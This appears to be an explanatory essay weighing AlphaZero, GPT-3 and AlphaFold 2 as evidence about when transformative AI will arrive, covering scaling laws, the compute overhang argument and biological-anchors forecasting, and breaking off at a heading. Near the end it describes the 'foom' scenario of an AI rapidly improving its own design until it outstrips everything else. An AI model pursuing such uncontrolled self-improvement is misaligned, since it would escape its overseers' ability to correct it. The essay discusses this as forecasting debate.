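# GPT-3, AlphaZero and AlphaFold as Evidence About How Soon Transformative AI Will Arrive

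## What the three systems did and what they are evidence about

AlphaZero, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 are three AI systems that appeared between 2017 and 2020. AlphaZero, from the London laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, and beat the leading program in each. GPT-3, from the American company OpenAI, is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, and it could do many language tasks after being shown a few examples. AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it won its field's blind test by a margin that surprised many specialists. The three systems are no longer new, and later language models have far surpassed GPT-3, but people with very different expectations about how soon much more powerful AI will arrive still regularly cite the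 same results in their arguments.

### Transformative AI, AGI and timelines

Much of this debate uses the term "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016) introduced for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He meant AI that sets off a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a higher bar than it sounds, and his colleague Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. A famous or very profitable product falls well short. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for the last two centuries, and Karnofsky says in *Forecasting transformative AI* that growth could reach 100% a year or more once such systems arrive.

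Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary, so a forecast of AGI means little without the forecaster's definition. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* distinguishes AGI, which is defined by what a system can do, from transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world. A narrower system that automated most of scientific research might be transformative without being an AGI. In principle, an AGI could also exist for some years and transform very little, for example because it cost too much to run.

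In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date of arrival, which a single year can at most summarize. In his 2021 essay, for example, Karnofsky gave more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, leaving roughly a third for later or never. His forecast was about AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. A milestone is evidence about timelines if learning of it should change probabilities like these.

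AlphaZero, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 met neither definition. Chess best shows why such results might still change a forecast. IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for two decades, but they depended on rules and weightings that strong players and programmers had worked out for chess alone. A win of that kind is mostly evidence about chess. If a program reaches the same level with no chess knowledge beyond the rules of the game, the result is also evidence about a method that may work elsewhere.

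DeepMind made this case itself in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), its announcement of the full results. It wrote that systems for real-world problems have to be flexible and cope with new situations. It conceded that existing systems often mastered one skill and then failed when the task changed slightly, and presented AlphaZero as an important step towards overcoming this.

GPT-3 attempted dozens of tasks with one set of parameters, which makes it the most direct evidence of the three about breadth. AlphaFold 2 worked on a single problem, but one that had been open in biology for more than 50 years. Solving it is at least relevant if transformative AI would consist largely of automated research, as in Karnofsky's version. The degree of relevance depends a good deal on how each system worked.

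### AlphaZero

AlphaZero was the last of three related systems that are easy to confuse. The original AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the great Go players, in 2016. Go had long been considered the hardest classic game for computers because it has an enormous number of possible positions and it is difficult to judge who is ahead. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) addressed both difficulties by using some neural networks to propose moves and others to evaluate positions. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), AlphaGo first studied 30 million moves by human experts, then improved further by playing against itself.

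AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned without the human games that the original AlphaGo had trained on. It started with only the rules and random moves. After three days of training it beat the original by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* adds that it played 4.9 million training games and used 4 processors, compared with 30 million games and 48 processors for its predecessor. David Silver, who led the work, took this to show that algorithms matter much more than computation and data. However, AlphaGo Zero also used four processors when it later played matches against AlphaZero, so that figure probably describes the machine it played on and is a poor guide to the computation used in training.

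AlphaZero used the AlphaGo Zero method without the parts that worked only for Go. DeepMind's preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reported early results. The full version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), appeared in *Science* with longer matches and a few different numbers.

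The method has three parts that feed each other. At the centre is a neural network with parameters θ. A board position s goes in, and two outputs come out:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a number that estimates the final result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

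Before each move, the program uses the network's first guess in a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many lines of play forward from the current position, one after another. At each branch, it favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves that it has rarely tried. When the search ends, the number of visits to each move yields a new list of probabilities, π. Because π reflects some looking ahead, it is generally a better guide than the initial p.

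Self-play closes the loop. The program plays a complete game against itself, choosing its moves from π on both sides, and the rules give the result z. Training then adjusts the parameters to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalizes errors in predicting the game's outcome. The term −πᵀ log p grows when the network's move probabilities differ from those the search found, and c‖θ‖² penalizes very large parameters. The network learns to predict immediately what the search took a long time to work out. The next search then starts from better predictions and explores good lines more deeply, which produces better games to learn from.

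This loop uses no human games, but it relies heavily on the rules. It needs them to determine exactly which position follows from each move in the search and to give each finished game an indisputable score.

AlphaZero differed only modestly from AlphaGo Zero, and nearly all the changes removed something. The rules of Go are unaffected by rotating or reflecting the board, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not do this, because pawns move only forward and chess and shogi therefore lack these symmetries. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, while AlphaZero estimated the expected result, because chess and shogi allow draws. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network had to win 55% of its games against the current best before it replaced it in generating training games. AlphaZero continually updated a single network instead. DeepMind also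 used the same architecture and settings for all three games, apart from the exploration noise and the learning rate schedule.

AlphaZero's training method was general, but it trained a separate copy for each game. The copy that played chess could not play Go, and people who cite AlphaZero for its generality do not always mention this.

Even so, the generality of the method was new. General game-playing programs already existed in 2018, but they were comparatively weak. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls it surprising that one architecture could handle all three games, and credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. Shogi has about 10⁷¹ possible positions, compared with 10⁴⁷ for chess, because players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The best shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions.

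Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero passed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after 4 hours, and the shogi champion Elmo after 2. These famous times are slightly misleading because they leave out how much hardware was used. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the self-play games, and another 16 of a newer type to train the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip. The same calculation for Go gives nearly 180 years. These totals are better evidence than the four-hour figure about how much computation progress requires.

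The match results are easiest to compare on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score. If one player is rated d points above another, the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players each expect 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91.

Against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, a score of 57% and a lead of only about 50 Elo points. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a lead of roughly 400 points, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, a lead of a little under 80. The chess lead looks small partly because strong players draw so often, and Silver and colleagues warned that draws compress the Elo scale in chess. AlphaZero's 155 wins to 6 losses leave little doubt that it was the better program. In Go, however, the AlphaGo Zero it played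 had trained for 700,000 steps, the same number as AlphaZero, whereas DeepMind had trained its best version for 3.1 million.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess under several sets of conditions, though the hardware could not be made truly equal, since Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero was designed for them. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses at a fixed minute per move. For the 2018 match, they gave each side three hours plus 15 seconds a move and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, the hardware used in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine, which it had learned to do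 without any human examples.

### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

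OpenAI used nearly the same design for GPT-3 as for its predecessor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). GPT-3 had 175 billion, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of these came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia.

GPT-3's novelty was in how people could use it. The usual approach in 2020 was to fine-tune a language model, which meant training it further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of a single task. Every new task needed a new dataset and produced a new, specialised model. With few-shot prompting, the user instead writes some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the model's input, followed by a new case. The model answers by continuing the text, and its parameters don't change. People can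 often pick up a language task from an instruction or a couple of examples, and Brown and colleagues gave this as one reason for wanting machines that could do the same.

On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with them. The previous best result was 68.0%. Without examples, nothing in the input indicates that the answer must be exactly one word, so a language model spreads probability over every reasonable continuation. A few completed passages in the input make the format clear.

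| Test | What it asks | GPT-3, few-shot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0%, earlier best |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions, from memory | 71.2% | 68.0%, a fine-tuned system that could look up documents |
| SuperGLUE | Average over eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0, best fine-tuned system |
| WiC (part of SuperGLUE) | Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 49.4% | 50%, guessing |

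The bottom two rows matter as much as the top two. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored slightly higher than BERT-Large, an older fine-tuned model that had scored 69.0, but far below the best model. On WiC it did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task, and none helped. They suspected a broader weakness in comparing two sentences, since the model was also poor at telling whether one statement follows from another.

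The OpenAI team trained seven smaller models alongside the full model, ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. This series is probably the most useful part of the paper for a forecaster. The error in predicting the next token fell as a power law as training computation grew. This pattern was already known from smaller models, and it held with slight deviations over a further hundredfold increase in computation. Scores on most tasks also rose fairly smoothly with size, but arithmetic scores did not. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time, whereas the full model got 100% on addition and 98.9% on subtraction. It scored 80.2% on three-digit addition and only 9 to 10% on five-digit problems.

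GPT-3 may have done well on some tests because it had already seen the answers. Its training text came from the web, where many test questions also appear, and a bug in the filter let some of them through. Retraining would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team searched for overlaps afterwards. It concluded that they made little difference on most tests, and it flagged or left out the results it doubted. Only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems appeared in the training text. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, a mistake people also make and one that is hard to explain if the model was only recalling memorized answers.

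It is unclear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its examples or recognised tasks it had met during training. Brown and colleagues defined their terms so as to leave this open. They inserted random punctuation between the letters of words and asked for the original word, a task that would rarely occur in ordinary text. The model succeeded 8% of the time with no examples and 67% with many. It almost always failed to read words spelled backwards, however many examples it got. People can cite the first result as evidence that the model was learning on the spot and the second as evidence that it was matching familiar patterns, but I doubt that either settles the matter.

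### AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of amino acids, called residues once in the chain, that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Reading a protein's sequence is cheap, but finding its shape by experiment takes months to years. By 2021 biologists had the sequences of billions of proteins but the shapes of only about 100,000, so a reliable way to predict shape from sequence would supply many of the missing shapes.

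DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in the 2018 round of the field's competition. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 system that solved most of this problem, was a completely different model. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains how it worked.

AlphaFold's main inputs are the protein's sequence and a set of related sequences from other organisms, lined up so that corresponding positions sit in the same column. It also uses known structures of similar proteins, where there are any. The related sequences can indicate which residues are close together in the folded protein. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to suit it, so their columns tend to vary together over evolutionary time.

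The network keeps one table of the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of residues, which is roughly a running estimate of how the two relate in space. Each table updates the other in 48 successive blocks, which DeepMind named the Evoformer. The design also uses the fact that if residue A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. The network updates the pair table in triangles of residues so that its estimates can fit one possible shape.

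A final stage converts the tables into a structure. It treats each residue as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. All the residues start at the same point, and the network moves and rotates them step by step until they form a protein. The output then goes back through the network several times for refinement. The final result gives three-dimensional coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens, with an estimate of how reliable each part is.

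DeepMind trained the network on structures deposited up to April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures. To extend this limited data, DeepMind used a first version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, then added the confident predictions to the training data for the final version. Training ran for about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, a small amount of hardware compared with AlphaZero's, though of a later generation.

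Claims to have predicted protein structures are hard to check, because a modeller who knows the answer can tune a method towards it. CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, was set up to address this and has run every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, and have not made public. Groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structures. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, but methods still could not accurately predict the structures of difficult proteins.

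CASP's main score is GDT_TS, the global distance test. One lays the predicted backbone over the real one as closely as possible and counts the percentage of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A perfect prediction scores 100. Structural biologists informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result, since experimental structures also contain errors.

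At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets. Jumper and colleagues report a typical backbone error of 0.96 ångströms over the best-fitting 95% of residues, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The accuracy mostly carried over to proteins outside the competition. On some 3,100 chains from newer structures, none with a close match in the training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. That test covered whole chains, which are harder to predict because the separate parts of a protein have to be positioned correctly relative to one another.

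AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. When DeepMind reran the CASP14 proteins without two large databases of sequences, many from microbes in soil and seawater, the average score dropped by 6.1 points, and a few proteins lost more than 20. AlphaFold 2 was also much less accurate on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein.

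### What each system needed

Each system depended on training data as well as its algorithm, and the data came from very different sources. AlphaZero could generate as many games as its computing power allowed, each with a definite result. OpenAI could collect hundreds of billions of words because people had already written them for other reasons. DeepMind had no comparable way to produce protein structures, and Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go* that AlphaFold was built on decades of experimental work by structural biologists. A forecaster who wants to extend any of these successes to another kind of work has to ask what training data would be available for it.

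| System | What it learned from | How one gets more of it | Knowledge of the task that its developers built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself, in a perfect simulator of the rules | More computation | The rules |
| GPT-3 | A large corpus of text, mostly from the web | More writing by people, or better collection of what exists | Almost none, apart from the examples in the prompt |
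| AlphaFold 2 | Decades of deposited structures, and very large databases of related sequences | Months to years of laboratory work per structure; sequences are much cheaper | The geometry of protein chains and the use of evolutionary relatives |

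## The case that scale and general methods bring advanced AI near

GPT-3 is the main evidence for people who think advanced AI is near. It needed mostly text and computation, and in 2020 a company could largely buy more of both. The argument is that training on one simple objective taught GPT-3 many skills, performance was still improving with model size at the predicted rate, and large companies could afford far more computation than OpenAI had used. On this view, much more capable systems were within reach, and nobody had to work out how intelligence works before building them.

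Gwern Branwen made this case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after the GPT-3 paper appeared. The hypothesis is that general intelligence comes from simple networks and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a scale nobody had yet reached. If so, the date of AGI depends mostly on when someone can pay for enough computation.

### One objective, many skills

Nobody trained GPT-3 to add, translate or unscramble words, but these skills help to predict the next token somewhere in a large enough body of text. Branwen suggests why a network would learn the skills themselves and not just memorize examples. Memorized answers and superficial patterns are the easiest things to learn, so a small network trained on limited data learns only those. A large network trained on varied data reaches a point where they no longer improve its predictions. It can store tens of thousands of sums,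 but there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and at some point a procedure for adding takes up less room than a list of answers.

This is a conjecture, as Branwen acknowledges, and GPT-3's results support it only partly. The model usually added three-digit numbers correctly but rarely managed five-digit ones. A person who had learned the general procedure for addition would not lose accuracy so sharply.

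The breadth of GPT-3's skills is more surprising given the design of its network. GPT-3 performs the same fixed amount of computation for every token, so it can't solve division problems in one step once the numbers are large enough. Yet the same model could write working code and fairly coherent dialogue. This could mean that much of what people call intelligence needs less machinery than expected, or that writing plausible code and dialogue is less demanding than it looks. A model can also get around the limit on computation by writing out its intermediate steps, because it gets another round of computation with each token it writes.

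### Returns to scale

Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss. For each token in a test text, they take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average −log p over the whole text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give the curve that fits the results in the GPT-3 paper:

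L(C) = (C / 3.47×10⁸)^(−0.048)

Here L is the loss in nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) and C is the training computation in petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a day. The effect of ten times more computation doesn't depend on where one starts:

L(10C) / L(C) = 10^(−0.048) ≈ 0.895

Each tenfold increase therefore cuts the loss by about 10.5%. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop-days, which gives the following predictions.

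| Training computation | Predicted loss, in nats per token | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 18% |
| 10 times GPT-3 | 1.55 | 21% |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 1.39 | 25% |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 1.24 | 29% |

(The last column is e^(−L), a geometric average.)

Loss falls slowly as computation grows, but small reductions in loss have already come with large gains in ability. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times more computation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that with exponents this small, huge increases in computation bring only modest gains. The full GPT-3 used about 13 times the computation of the 13-billion-parameter version. By the formula, an increase of that size lowers the loss by roughly 12%, yet two-digit addition became reliable between the two models.

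In 2020, people were impressed that the curve had continued at all. Branwen had expected it to bend before models reached 100 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues quote a critique from earlier that year, which concluded that adding orders of magnitude was not the way forward because one doubling in model size had gained only 1.5% on LAMBADA, the last-word test. GPT-3 then comfortably beat the record on that test. Henighan and colleagues found curves of the same form for images, video and mathematics problems, using nearly the same network for each. That makes it harder to dismiss the GPT-3 curve as a peculiarity of web text.

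Still, there are good reasons to distrust the bottom rows of the table. The formula falls towards zero as C grows, but no model can reach a loss of zero because some text is truly unpredictable. Henighan and colleagues could estimate where the loss would level off for images, but not for language, even with GPT-3's data. As *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, a fit also holds only for a given type of network, training text and training procedure. And in earlier work on scaling, OpenAI had predicted that the trend would break down at around 10,000 petaflop-days. That is less than three times the compute GPT-3 used, and all the projections in the table lie beyond it.

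### The overhang

In the summer of 2020, Andy Jones asked *Are we in an AI overhang?* He used "overhang" to mean a period when people could already build transformative AI but have not, because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody does realise it, the resulting system is much more capable than everyone expected.

His argument mostly compares budgets. He estimated that training GPT-3 took $5 million for computation and perhaps another $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, which he rounded to $100 billion a year for all three. GPT-3's computation came to 0.005% of that. A project costing $1 billion would be 1%, and Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from market. Branwen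 made the same point by putting GPT-3 at around a ten-thousandth of a Manhattan Project.

Computation might also have been cheaper than OpenAI's bill suggested. The $5 million estimate assumes chips that cost $10,000 each and run for a year at well below top speed, or about $1,000 per petaflop-day. Jones calculated that the best consumer graphics cards could in theory provide a petaflop-day for $25. At these two prices, a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation would cost $3.6 billion or $91 million. He doubted that anyone could get near the lower price, because GPT-3 would then have arrived much sooner, and assumed a cost of about $1 billion.

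Jones went through the other things that might get in the way:

- **Text.** By the rule then current, the data needed grows with the square root of computation, so a thousandfold increase calls for about 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books contain more than that, and he expected no shortage.
- **Chips.** GPT-3 took about 500 chip-years, or 1% of what Nvidia, the main supplier, sold to data centres in a quarter. Several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust the supply.
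- **Networking.** Connecting 500,000 chips is a very different problem from connecting 500. He was unsure how serious it would be.
- **Running costs.** GPT-3 could write about 500 pages for a dollar. A model a thousand times larger would cost about $2 a page, which is still cheap next to a human writer.

One commenter on the post asked why Google hadn't already pursued scaling if it was so promising. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and had far more money than OpenAI. Branwen replied that Google's researchers did not believe in scaling. He said DeepMind expected to build AGI out of many brain-like modules, each of which somebody would have to invent, while OpenAI was too small to compete that way and had bet on scale. If he was right, spending in 2020 was low more because of researchers' opinions than because of any technical limit, and those opinions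 could change quickly.

*On AI and Compute* reports an earlier, more sceptical calculation by Ryan Carey. He observed that the computation used in the largest AI projects was doubling every 3.5 months, while the amount a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly. Most of the growth therefore came from bigger budgets, and even companies the size of Google could sustain it for only about two and a half years. The pace seems to have slowed already by the time of GPT-3. According to Branwen, GPT-3 used only twice as much computation as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier. At the old rate, the increase would have been more than 400-fold. This weakens any forecast that extends the 3.5-month trend, but it helps Jones's argument because it means that companies were spending less than they could have.

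### Why lower loss does not say which abilities appear

The argument so far predicts a model's loss. Loss matters only as a guide to what the model can do, and predicting abilities from loss is much harder than predicting loss itself.

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any one skill. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from nearly hopeless on these tokens (a loss of 5 nats) to perfect. Its average loss falls by only 0.00005 nats. Ten times more computation lowers the average by about 0.18 nats, so a model could learn to do arithmetic perfectly without visibly changing the loss curve. Two models with the same loss could also have quite different abilities. In his 2022 review, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen uses the same fact to explain why reasoning comes late. Memorizing facts often helps a model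 predict the next token, whereas reasoning helps only occasionally, so the model learns many facts first.

Henighan and colleagues found experimental evidence both for and against the benefits of scale. They took models trained to generate images and trained them further to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size even after the image-generation loss had almost stopped falling, so the last small reductions in loss can carry a lot of useful information. On mathematics problems harder than those in training, however, results depended almost entirely on how well a model did on the training problems, and larger models had no advantage over smaller ones that did equally well on those.

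Forecasters can also try to fit the relationship between loss and performance directly, without a theory to explain it. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plots GPT-3's benchmark accuracy against loss for 11 categories of task, then uses a scaling law to predict the loss of larger models and, from that, their accuracy. This is a sensible way to forecast benchmark scores, but it works less well for abilities that appear abruptly, as accurate two-digit addition did, and it can't forecast a skill that nobody has a test for.

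Branwen asked how anyone could predict what would emerge and when, but offered no method. Jones thought investment could grow by another factor of a thousand if a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation clearly outperformed people across much of the economy. Otherwise, he thought progress would slow to the pace of hardware improvements and the result would be a much better Google. He found the first outcome plausible, but his arithmetic about budgets could not support that judgement.

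### From GPT-3 to a date

Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a model in 2020 that replaces this judgement with an explicit assumption. She used the human brain as a guide to how much computation a transformative system would need, which is why people call the model "biological anchors".

Astral Codex Ten's *gpt 3* summarizes the central calculation. Cotra supposed that a human-level system would need about 10¹⁶ operations per second to run. If each parameter accounts for about 10 of these, the system has about 10¹⁵ parameters, compared with roughly 10¹¹ for GPT-3. Scaling laws from earlier machine learning projects then give the cost of training a model of that size:

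training computation ≈ H × 10³⁰ operations

H is the horizon, roughly the number of seconds of experience the model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model gets feedback after every token, so H is close to 1. Someone learning to run a company may wait years for feedback, so H could reach many millions.

The last step is to estimate when someone could afford that much computation. Cotra projected that hardware would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days are about 3×10²³ operations, so with H = 1 the target is about three million times as large, or nearly 22 doublings away. If the three trends together doubled the available computation every year, developers would reach the target in about 2042. With H = 1,000, they would need ten more doublings and reach it in about 2052. These round numbers are only illustrative.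 Cotra spread her probability over several horizons and anchors, and her median was around 2050.

GPT-3 informs this calculation by showing how far the largest models still had to go, and its results extended the scaling laws that Cotra relied on. It also bears on the horizon length, H, which is probably the most important unknown. GPT-3 picked up many skills from feedback on single tokens. The more that short-horizon training can teach, the less long-horizon training is needed, and the earlier the forecast date. A forecaster who thinks GPT-3 learned only superficial versions of those skills will choose a larger H and get a later date.

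The other anchors differ enormously. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years performs about 10²⁴, only three times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 still fell far short of human ability, which is a reason to give that anchor little weight, as Cotra did. The computation in the whole of animal evolution is roughly 10⁴¹ operations. With a range this wide, the final date depends heavily on how one weights the anchors, and GPT-3 provides only a little evidence about how to do that.

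### The opposite reading of the same paper

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), although an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, was annoyed by the same results the week they appeared. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, he wrote that GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what a much larger transformer could do before people knew. He thought GPT-3 made the same point at a larger scale, when everyone already knew it.

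His main criticism concerned few-shot learning. If GPT-3 learned from the examples in its input, it should keep improving as it gets more of them. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, he found that one example helped but further ones added little. He was also puzzled that OpenAI's arithmetic tests gave the model 50 solved problems before each new one, and he asked what the fiftieth could add to the first 49. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, it shouldn't need the examples. If it was working out the rules of an unfamiliar system on the spot, that would be a remarkable general ability, and he doubted that even OpenAI believed it was doing so. He thought the examples most likely helped the model select among skills it already had.

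nostalgebraist would have preferred more of another experiment. OpenAI gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word and asked for a sentence using it, a kind of task that developmental linguists set for children and that the psychologist Gary Marcus had pressed in criticizing GPT-2. The model succeeded six times out of six. OpenAI stopped there and spent most of the paper on some 40 benchmarks that he found far less interesting, and on several of these GPT-3 was merely adequate.

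Like nostalgebraist, Branwen thought that the standard benchmarks missed what was new in GPT-3, and wrote that nothing in the scores would lead a reader to expect the variety and humour of its writing. But nostalgebraist judged the paper by the level GPT-3 had reached and by how little new it did there, while Branwen looked at the slope of the curve and how little it would cost to move further along it. The slope is the better guide to timelines, provided that it continues and that the unmeasured abilities grow with it. nostalgebraist's criticisms mostly concern that second condition. His 2021 draft, *larger language models may disappoint you*, develops them, arguing that few-shot scores leave people unsure what a model can do and that people should study models in more natural conditions. He published it with a warning that he no longer endorsed all of it.

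### What later models showed

Jones wrongly expected projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3 within months. Nine months later, nobody had announced one, and he called his own post "shrill" and admitted that persuading people with large budgets was much harder than he had thought. But by 2022 several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3, and Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres had grown from $0.7 billion in mid-2019 to $3.8 billion. Budgets did have room for larger projects, but that room can go unused for years, so a forecaster cannot get a date from it alone.

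Returns to scale continued, but with a different balance between model size and training text. In 2020 the fitted curves implied that a developer with ten times more computation should make the model about five times larger and less than double its training text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla model showed that this was a poor use of computation. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens for each. A smaller model trained on more text gave much better results for the same computation budget. From this Branwen predicted that parameter counts in models of the standard type would stop growing. Chinchilla's improvement on the old curve supports short timelines, but it also made text scarcer than Jones had expected. By 2026 *Practical Scaling Laws* was addressing how to convert computation into performance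 when data is the limit.

Branwen has annotated his 2022 predictions as they came due, up to 2025. He says his most important mistake was expecting the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. They rushed to do so after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He also predicted that size alone would make image models resistant to deliberately misleading inputs. In 2025 he marked this as unproven, because researchers had dropped that line of work, partly as they moved to smaller models. He correctly predicted continued gains from methods that get more out of an existing model, such as having it reason in writing before it answers.

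That last success complicates the scaling hypothesis a little. ChatGPT was an improved version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further on people's judgements of its answers. Later systems added written reasoning and much else to next-token prediction. Progress since 2020 therefore supports the forecast that capabilities would grow quickly more than the idea that size alone would produce them. The distinction may not matter much for estimating a date, since the extra methods were found within a few years and worked on top of the large models.

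nostalgebraist reviewed his own post later and still endorsed most of it, including the complaint that "meta-learning", OpenAI's term for what happens in few-shot prompting, had confused people. He withdrew the claim that the paper was about as uninteresting as a paper on transformers could be, since it was worth knowing what such a large jump in scale would do. He had also assumed that nobody would use prompting in practice and that OpenAI was only illustrating a property of the model. OpenAI meant it literally, and its decision to sell access to GPT-3 on that basis took him by surprise. Prompting a general model in plain language has since become the normal way to use one, so on this point the dull benchmark paper was a better guide to the future than its critic allowed.

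## The case that capability can arrive suddenly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI for two decades, thinks nobody can measure how far the best systems still have to go, which forecasts based on scaling assume is possible. He cites AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 as cases in which ability jumped. His conclusion is more about how fast AI could advance, and with how much warning, than about when. If ability can jump, a system that looks decades away from general intelligence may be only a few years away.

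### The foom debate

Yudkowsky had been arguing about this with the economist Robin Hanson since 2008, and their exchanges are collected in a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. They used the word "foom" for a sudden, local takeoff, in which one AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and within weeks or hours is far more capable than anything else in the world. They disagreed about whether a single project could get that far ahead of everyone else, but both expected machine intelligence to matter enormously, and neither claimed to know which decade it would arrive in.

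Yudkowsky thought architecture, the basic design of a mind, mattered most. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear reactors, so he inferred that a small change in design can bring a huge gain in general ability. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written some 15 years after the debate began, he guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level. Hanson thought people owed their success mainly to content, the knowledge, skills and tools they had accumulated since acquiring language. He expected that an AI would need much of that content, that many companies would supply it, and that the whole economy would speed up together.

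### What AlphaGo Zero added

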